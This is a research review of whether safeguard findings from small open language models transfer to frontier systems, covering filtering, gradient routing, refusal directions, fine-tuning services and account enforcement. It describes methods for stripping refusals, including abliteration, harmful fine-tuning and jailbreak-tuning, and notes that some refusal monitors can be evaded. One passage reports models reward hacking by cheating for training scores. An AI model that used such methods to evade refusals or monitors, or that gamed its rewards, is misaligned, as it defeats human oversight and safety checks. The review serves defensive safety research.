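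Filtering protects against misuse better in a closed model than in an open one, even if it removes the same knowledge from both. A company that runs a closed model can control its search tools, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of the filtered material. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. But anyone who downloads an open model can connect it to any source and run it without monitoring.

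## Where knowledge and refusal are stored in the network

Hazardous text that gets past a data filter can affect any part of the network. If hazardous knowledge were confined to one identifiable part, a developer could delete that part after training. Researchers call this confinement "knowledge localization". Some look for it in ordinary trained models by searching for the parts that a piece of knowledge or a behaviour depends on. Others impose it by choosing a part before training and steering the knowledge into it.

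A safeguard that targets the place where knowledge or refusal is stored depends on locating it correctly in the model being protected. RMU, for instance, usually works on the seventh layer, but a larger model typically has more layers, and its seventh may have a different function. The location can change even when model size doesn't. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training moved one 7-billion-parameter model's representation of refusal to an earlier layer. A monitor that kept reading the old layer might stop working.

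A search for where a trained model stores a concept can also miss parts of it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers pruned the parts linked to it, and suggests that finding the exact sub-network after training is very hard. Imposed localization removes the need for this search, but the developer still has to check that the knowledge stayed inside the chosen part.

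### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and an algorithm then calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Any text can change any parameter. Gradient routing still uses the whole network to make the prediction, but it blocks some of the changes depending on the text, so that hazardous text mainly changes the part of the network reserved for it.

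This has an advantage over filtering out labelled hazardous text because it can also confine what the network learns from related text that nobody has labelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. Afterwards the words most closely tied to that position also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has become useful for a subject, it also helps to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

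Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word pieces related to virology and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little ordinary web text, and then retrained it briefly on two texts from WMDP's biology forget set. The table gives the model's prediction loss, where higher means worse.

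| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology forget set | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone hurt the model's performance slightly more on ordinary text than on biology. The damage was greater on biology only after the repair, when the loss remained 0.182 higher on biology and 0.032 higher on web text. On average, the model then gave the correct next token about 17% less probability in biology (1 − e^−0.182) and 3% less in web text. The biology gap hardly shrank when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

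This is decent evidence that routing a few words can localize a wider subject, but weak evidence that it would work as a safeguard, because the remaining gap is small and a determined attacker would use far more than two texts.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process each position separately. SGTM reserves a few of both:

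1. Before training, set aside some attention heads and neurons in every layer. In the main test these were 1 head of 32 and 64 neurons of 4,096.
2. Sort the training text into labelled forget text, labelled retain text and unlabelled text.
3. On forget text, calculate the changes for the whole network but apply only those to the reserved parameters.
4. On retain text, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
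5. On unlabelled text, train everything as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

Leaving aside the details of the optimizer, the update for parameter j on text x is

θ_j ← θ_j − η × m_j(x) × g_j(x)

where g_j is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. The mask m_j(x) is 0 when x is labelled forget text and j lies outside the reserved part, and 1 otherwise. Cloud and colleagues had masked the signals passing backwards between parts of the network. That disturbs the gradients of other parameters too, and it still lets some forget text change parameters that the developer will keep.

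Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. They compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

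| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Compute penalty, related subjects | Compute penalty, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 350 | 38% | 5–6% |

A compute penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because their models were trained on additional general articles in place of the ones removed.

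SGTM therefore withstood fine-tuning seven times as long as RMU and about as long as filtering. It also removed more biology knowledge before the fine-tuning, with a penalty of 99% against 95% or 96% for the filters. These penalties correspond to effective compute slowdowns of about 100 times for SGTM and 20 to 25 times for the filters. Shilov and colleagues checked whether the SGTM model relearned biology slowly just because it was a slightly worse model. They compared it with filtered models stopped early, at a similar general loss, and it still took about as long to relearn as the weak filter's model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, so part of the removal was probably shallow.

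Strict masking has a drawback for a developer who wants to give trusted users the full model. SGTM's penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion, because so few parameters could learn it. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the penalty was 30% before deletion and still 88% afterwards.

### Leakage from unlabelled text

If unlabelled hazardous text trains the whole network, some of its content will end up outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues measure this as

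leakage = F_equivalent / F_unlabelled

F_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM model's training data. F_equivalent is the number of forget tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on the forget set if the rest of its training data were retain text. For a data filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from any forget text that the filter misses.

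They measured leakage on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In their worked example, one-fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. Absorption seems to be the reason. When Shilov and colleagues looked at the size of the gradients, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters even with no masking. The evidence is less tidy for the other parameters, where Spanish and English produced changes of similar size.

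Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. If the trend continued, labelling errors would cause less leakage in larger models, which is the opposite of the worry about filters.

But as with relearning, the share can fall while the amount rises, in this case if the unlabelled hazardous text grows faster than leakage falls. The models also differed in more than size. Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 neurons per layer in every model, which is one in eight for the smallest and one in 32 for the largest. They also left out a correction, used elsewhere in their work, for words whose probability collapses after deletion. Such a collapse raises the loss without removing knowledge, so the true leakage could be higher.

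Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, not direct evidence about models with billions of parameters. Their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results.

### Imposed localization in larger models

Later work has tested models much larger than 254 million parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer can switch each module on for trusted users or delete it before publishing the weights. At every size, switching off the modules gave results close to those of data filtering. Larger models fell further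 behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subjects, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning recovered less.

This hundredfold range is the best evidence that imposed localization persists as models get larger. However, the 2- and 5-billion-parameter results come from single runs, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between model size and their training settings. The result was harmless, but it suggests that settings chosen on small models may need adjusting on large ones. Roland and colleagues also didn't test whether later instruction or safety training would preserve the separation.

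The size comparison used fully labelled data, so it does not test the leakage trend. Roland and colleagues tested incomplete labels only at 800 million parameters. With half the labels missing, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, while a filtered model did as well as one trained with 85%. The modules therefore limited this knowledge much better than filtering did, but fell far short of removing it.

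Gradient routing has also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, but for a different purpose. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by cheating. They added two small sets of neurons to an existing model, sent training updates from detected cheating to only one set, and later deleted that set.

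In an 8-billion-parameter model, penalizing the cheating that a monitor could detect led the model to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the rate was close to zero after deletion. A 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded examples that included cheating, and after deletion it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it. Routing can therefore separate a behaviour in a fairly large model, but hazardous knowledge that a model picks up throughout pretraining may be harder to confine.

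### One direction for refusal

The best-known case of found localization concerns refusal. The numbers in a model's activations can be treated as coordinates, which mark a point in a space with often thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases. The strength of the pattern in the activations x is a single number,

s = r · x

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1.

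*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found that refusal in each model largely depended on one direction in its activations. Suppressing that direction made the model answer many harmful requests, while strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

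This finding transferred better than most findings about mechanism, holding across a 40-fold range of model sizes and several training recipes. The effect was about as strong in Qwen at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but somewhat weaker in the larger versions of Llama 2.

The result also encouraged researchers to design defences and monitors around a single direction. Such safeguards would fail if a model had another way to control refusal.

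### Several directions, and a separate one for harmfulness

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such alternatives and found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe each region as a cone, made up of all the mixtures

λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_n b_n

in which the b's are directions at right angles to one another and none of the λs is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

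Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that met this standard. A monitor that reads only one of them could show a normal value while another is being suppressed.

Wollschläger and colleagues found these directions by optimisation, which looks for any direction that works, so a model may not normally use them all. But they also showed that changing a prompt can weaken at least one of the independent directions, so ordinary inputs can affect it.

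In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Some concerned safety, while others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees).

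Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions, and the refusals differed mainly in style. Joad and colleagues trace this to a core of internal features that all the kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to each kind. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

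The single-direction account was incomplete, but much of it still holds, because one direction can be enough to turn refusal up or down even if the model represents refusals in several ways. Joad and colleagues studied only three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their work whether the same is true of larger models.

A model may also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether they treated the instructions as harmful. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, a model can still represent a request as harmful when a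 jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

This could be useful, because a monitor might detect harmful requests even after an attacker has disabled refusals. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together. But researchers must first be sure they have found harmfulness and not something that accompanies it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the readings of a supposed harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Such a direction could work on one set of prompts and fail on prompts that end differently.

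### Whether storage changes with size

Little of this work compares model sizes directly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones appeared to support cones with more dimensions. They suggest that wider activations leave more room for separate directions. The smallest model's activations have 1,536 numbers and the largest's have 5,120. If so, a safeguard that covers every refusal direction in a small model may miss some in a large one.

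This is consistent with the 2024 result at 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction could control refusal in large models, but they did not rule out others. Neither study shows how many independent refusal directions a frontier model has.

Young explains that how well a model keeps its refusals under attack is not reliable evidence of how it stores refusal. A model might resist because it spreads refusal over many directions, because its architecture weakens the particular edit, or because later layers compensate for the damage. The comparisons of release pairs and of 24 open models also showed no simple trend with age or size.

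Larger models may separate knowledge of different subjects earlier in training. Glarou and Jaggi varied when they began suppressing medical knowledge, and starting late gave the most resistance to relearning at every model size they compared. But at 521 million parameters, starting at the very beginning kept about 85% of that resistance and harmed biology and general knowledge less than starting 60% of the way through. In smaller models, starting early lost more of the resistance.

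Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a small model still uses the same internal features for medicine and other subjects, so suppressing medicine damages the others, while a larger model may already have separated them. This would also help explain why leakage fell with model size. But they inferred this from the models' losses, without locating the features. A larger model might instead be better at repairing the damage as training continues.

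## Capabilities and outer defences that small open models lack

The location of hazardous knowledge in a network matters only if the network has such knowledge. Small open models have less of it than frontier systems, and they usually lack the filters, data screening and account rules that a company puts around a closed model. A study of small models can therefore underestimate both the danger that a frontier system's safeguards have to contain and the protection the whole system provides.

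### What removing the safeguards releases

Dombrowski and colleagues scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it answered. They removed safeguards by harmful fine-tuning and by abliteration, which edits a model to suppress its refusals. The table gives the scores for biology, calculated from the results published for each model.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After abliteration |
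|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
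| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues call the rise in score after safeguards are removed the safety gap. It generally widens with model size in both families. Most of the original Llama models answered almost no dangerous requests, so their gap grew because the larger models knew more and complied more once the safeguards were gone. In Qwen2.5, the gap after fine-tuning grew by 0.18 between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but about four-fifths of that came from better refusals in the original model. The score of the fine-tuned model, which is what an attacker would end up with, rose by only 0.04.

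The smallest Qwen2.5 model had no gap to measure because it answered 74% of the biology requests before anyone tampered with it, and fine-tuning made it worse on both parts of the score.

The method used to remove safeguards can matter as much as model size. The abliterated 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter one because it answered 98% of the requests, while the larger model answered 80%. The larger model was more accurate on WMDP's biology questions, at 85% against 74%, and would have scored 0.83 if it had also answered 98% of the requests. Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a good abliterated version of it, so a capable attacker could probably get more from the largest model than the table shows.

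Raw accuracy also makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, since guessing alone gives 25%. On the cybersecurity questions, the original Llama models with 1 and 405 billion parameters scored 36% and 62%, a ratio of 1.7. After the same correction for guessing as for the PINT results, the shares of questions they could answer without guessing were about 15% and 49%, a ratio of 3.4. The score also leaves out the quality of the answers. After harmful fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model's rating on harmless trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the 405-billion-parameter model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Correcting for guessing and correcting for answer quality both make the growth with size steeper.

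### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a score starts so close to its minimum that it has little room to fall. The smallest Llama model's cybersecurity score is only 11 percentage points above chance, so even a perfect unlearning method could lower it by only that much, while the largest model's score could fall by 37 points. A method that removed half of what each model knew would lower the smallest model's score by 5.5 points, which a tester could easily mistake for noise, and the largest model's by 18.5.

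This is why researchers who filter pretraining data in very small models use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Small models can answer some easier questions, but such questions make the test less representative of the expert help that matters for misuse.

Floor effects are worse for skills than for facts. Attacking a computer network takes many steps. If a model fails at the second step, it gets the same score whether or not a safeguard would have stopped it at the tenth, so a safeguard that does nothing can appear to work perfectly.

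### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained specialised versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

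They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, an earlier open model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 on every test and hardly improved on the original.

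Models in this study scored zero on two kinds of test for different reasons. The released model scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so refusals don't explain this result. The models weren't capable enough, so these networks could not have shown whether a safeguard worked.

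Earlier studies had already shown that further training removes refusals, and an 8-billion-parameter model would have been enough to show it again. But experiments on a model that size could not have shown how the capability behind those refusals compares with that of human experts or a frontier model, or how much an expensive attempt to add capability would achieve. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the cybersecurity failures to weaknesses in general skills, such as time management, in which the model had already been trained extensively. If the same attempt had failed on a small model, the obvious explanation would have been that the model was too small.

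The test measured what OpenAI's team could achieve in 2025, which is not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were fairly small and their software set-up was simple. They also did not give competing open models the same training, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of open models has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

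The study also helps to interpret the report that data filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous text and roughly halved several biology-related collections. gpt-oss then did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that cut. This comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data, which is far milder than dropping every flagged document, as *Deep Ignorance* did for its web text. The result is therefore weak evidence that thorough filtering would fail in a large model.

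### Similar tests of open models in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran the closest recent equivalent. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion of them per token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes a smaller version with 276 billion parameters that uses 12 billion per token. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports training versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open models offered.

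This is useful evidence from models more than 100 times the size of a typical small open model, but the test was weaker than OpenAI's. The company that ran it trained the models to comply but doesn't mention a second stage of training to make them more capable in dangerous fields. It also reports its conclusions without scores.

Wallace and colleagues had already pointed out another drawback of comparing each release only with existing open models. If ten successive releases each add 2 points to a dangerous-capability score, each change may look negligible, though together they add 20 points. A developer therefore needs a fixed threshold in addition to the comparison.

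Other developers have said less about worst cases. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that its 816-billion-parameter model had additional safety post-training and met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results and does not describe a test with the safeguards removed.

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The previous best open model reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies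 concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

OpenAI's networks and this one are different tests, so the scores aren't comparable. Still, a large open model can now get far enough into a simulated attack for researchers to see whether a safeguard stops it, which gpt-oss could not do a year earlier.

Even the best open models may still score very low on longer tasks. Amazon (2026) compared leading models on several coding tests when it released its open model Ergo. On one public test, the best open model scored 77.9%, slightly above Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best open model scored 20.5% and Fable scored 72.6%. These are ordinary programming tasks, but a safeguard against a long, autonomous cyberattack would probably also be hard to test on any open model,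 because the model might fail at the attack even without the safeguard.

### Input and output classifiers

Researchers can study input and output classifiers without the frontier models they protect. Several are open, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Thinking Machines advises anyone who builds a product on Inkling to add this kind of classifier. Researchers can put one around a small open model and measure how many harmful requests get past both. If a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals 30% of the time, and the classifier misses 5% of those cases, the combined success rate is

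0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%

The 5% miss rate has to be measured on requests that already got past the model. A classifier's average miss rate on other requests may be much lower, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifier.

This sort of experiment can compare designs and show whether two layers tend to fail together. But a small model can't produce the long expert answers that a frontier system's output classifier has to judge, so there is a floor effect here too.

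Researchers testing open models also can't reproduce a company's real traffic. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company might find that many false alarms unacceptable and make the classifier less sensitive, which would let more harmful requests through. A researcher with a few hundred harmless test prompts would probably see no false alarms.

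UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that users can often remove safety classifiers from open models, though the effort varies. We can therefore learn something about a hosted service from results obtained with a classifier in place, but very little about what someone can do with the weights on their own hardware.

Comparisons between open and closed models often mix up the effects of training and outer filters. Inkling's model card reports results on a safety test called FORTRESS, where six open models scored between 36.0% and 78.0% on adversarial requests and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. On the test's harmless requests, Fable scored only 55.1%, while the open models scored at least 90%. Training, outer filters or both could explain these results, and the scores alone can't show which. On StrongREJECT, all nine models in the comparison scored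 between 98.0% and 99.8%, so that test no longer distinguishes between them.

A model available both as a download and through its developer's service allows a cleaner comparison. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with the company's filter on, and through another host that ran the open weights without it. The model used written reasoning only in the first set-up, so any difference could come from the reasoning instead of the filter. The same design with the same reasoning setting in both set-ups would measure what the filter adds.

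### Screening training data and testing the result

A company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's data before training and test the model afterwards. Not every company has done both. When Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, examined three such services, OpenAI's and Amazon's had moderation to prevent harmful fine-tuning, while Google's Vertex AI did not. (Amazon's service was the one that offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.)

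Researchers can study data screening quite well with open models. They can build a screen from an open classifier, train a small model on whatever gets through, and see whether it still refuses harmful requests. But the right strictness for a small model may not be right for a frontier model, because larger models in most families learn more from each harmful example. If a small model's refusals weaken after 100 missed examples and a large model's after 50, the large model's screen has to miss half as many. Murphy and colleagues likewise suggest that companies may need to match the sensitivity of their moderation to each model's susceptibility.

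Tests of the finished model are also easy to imitate. A tester asks the fine-tuned model n harmful questions and blocks it if it answers any of them. If the training has made the model answer a share q of such questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a model has lost most of its refusals, so that each test question has a 90% chance of revealing the change, two questions will reveal it 99% of the time. But a hundred questions will reveal a hidden behaviour less than 10% of the time if it appears on only one question in 1,000. These probabilities don't depend on the model's size, so work on small models should be a good guide to the kinds of change that such tests miss.

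Outsiders can't learn by studying small open models how a company's own test works, or how the company weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Bowen and colleagues had to submit training jobs to OpenAI's service to find out that it blocked some fine-tuned GPT models. Testing for dangerous capabilities, unlike testing for refusals, also requires a model that has such capabilities.

### Account enforcement

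The developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall open weights, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer of an open model can't trace misuse to its source, and that users get fixes only if they choose to install them. It concludes that developers should set stricter capability limits for open releases than for closed ones.

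Enforcement matters most against attackers who keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards of 54 models. For biological weapons, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once 47% of the time. But suppose the provider closes an account after each failed attempt with probability d. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of any success before the account closes is

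p / (p + d × (1 − p))

If each attempt has a 6.2% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 25% chance of ever succeeding with that account, however many attempts they are willing to make. If the chance of a ban is 50%, this falls to about 12%. Without bans, it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. An attacker can open more accounts, so identity checks matter as well.

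In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. A closed provider would have hundreds of chances to notice those tries, while someone running open weights can make them unobserved, at least until they attack a live system.

Open models of any size are nearly useless for studying this layer, because the evidence consists of user records, identity checks and patterns across accounts. Researchers can simulate an enforcement policy, as the formula does, but only a provider knows the real value of d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that providers' controls and monitoring also make it harder for outside testers to find flaws in closed models directly.

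Hosted fine-tuning of an open model falls between the two arrangements. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it argues that a provider can offer this kind of service as a stage before releasing a model's weights, while it can still monitor customers and revoke their access. Once the weights are public, a banned customer can download them.

### Do open-model studies apply to moderated services?

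Murphy and colleagues found that fine-tuning could remove nearly all refusals from models sold by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even where a service had moderation. They argue that earlier studies of open models and older closed ones "tell us little" about current commercial models, because companies now guard their fine-tuning services.

Whether they are right depends on what one wants to know. The chance that a customer succeeds in misusing a fine-tuning service is roughly

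P = s × w × t × u

where s is the chance that the training data passes screening, w is the chance that training on it removes the model's refusals, t is the chance that the result passes the company's tests, and u is the chance that the customer then gets harmful help before enforcement steps in. Each is conditional on the steps before it. Experiments on open weights measure only w. If w were 0.9 and each of the others 0.5, P would be about 0.11, so someone who took the open-model result as a forecast for the service would be wrong by a factor of eight.

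In that sense their argument is sound, but their own result suggests that the earlier open-model studies were a good guide to how vulnerable the weights would be. The closed models lost their refusals much as open ones had, and the open-model finding applied almost directly to Google's service, which had no screening.

The earlier studies left open the important possibility that data mild enough to pass a moderated service's screen might be too mild to remove refusals. In the formula, a strict screen could lower w as well as s. Murphy and colleagues showed that the screens of the time were not strict enough to stop attackers from removing refusals, which nobody could have learned from open weights alone.

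Murphy and colleagues also tested two open models with 8 billion parameters to see which training conditions mattered. Both could lose their refusals, but one factor that made the damage worse in several closed models had inconsistent effects in the small ones. They suspect that this has to do with the strength of the model. The main finding therefore held across open and closed models, but the effect of this factor, which would matter to someone designing a defence, did not hold consistently.

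By this formula, an open-model result would be most informative if it identified a defence that made w very small for a frontier model's weights, because P would then be small even if every outer layer failed. A high w only sets an upper limit on P, which may be far lower. Murphy and colleagues advise companies to show that a fine-tunable model could not cause severe harm even if all its safeguards failed. A closed developer that follows this advice has to test the frontier model itself, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

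## What the evidence implies for research on open models

People who defend outside research on small open models usually give four reasons why it is useful even if a closed developer has to test its own frontier model.

### The case for small open models

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let independent researchers replicate results and check developers' safety claims. Qi and colleagues could rerun the attacks on TAR only because its developers had released the defended model. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside teams have found that the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Outside testing was needed to reveal this gap, though it is smaller than it sounds because a step usually covers several examples.

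Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone, without the data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that full openness makes research easier to reproduce but also gives attackers more to work with. This objection is weaker for small models, which have fewer hazardous capabilities.

**Researchers can look inside the model.** CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the main benefits of open models come from letting anyone access, inspect and alter their weights. OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed, told an American government inquiry that open weights had helped academics study the internals of AI models. But a large model may store refusal in a different layer or along more directions than a small one, so findings from inside the small model are only hypotheses about the large one.

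Researchers can pretrain several small models that differ only in their safety data, which outsiders can't do with a frontier system. Casper and colleagues see some value in studying how behaviours emerge in simple settings, but they expect the evidence most relevant to risk to come from realistic changes to the training data of frontier models.

**Small experiments take little compute.** At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 10 billion parameters uses as much compute as a hundred at 1 billion. A team with a fixed budget can try many more ideas on small models, including ideas that will probably fail.

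### How often safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has long taken the opposite view. In 2023 it gave the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 blog post, tests this kind of claim on 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored 477 of them on how much their main result depended on frontier models.

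| Dependence on frontier models | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models, or none, were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were essential | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Control and monitoring had the highest share of frontier-dependent work of any subfield, at 8.9%. In that subfield, a weak model may be unable to evade supervision. The labels are rough. When the post's author labelled ten papers by hand, the language model's labels matched on only five, though none of the disagreements involved the frontier-dependent category. The data also exclude unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest.

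The bigger problem is that the categories don't account for transfer. One paper on adversarial training counts as not needing frontier models because its method worked on Llama-2-7B-chat and two older models, regardless of whether it would work on a frontier system. The figures are therefore good evidence that researchers can establish results without frontier models, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those results transfer.

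### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that nobody has tested the extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues raise it about unlearning, where experiments use small forget sets as well as small models. Researchers often raise it about their own work. *RACC* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how thoroughly a set of safety tests covers a model, used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and leaves frontier models as an open question. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used only small models, and *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) went no higher than 70 billion parameters, in both cases because computing power was limited.

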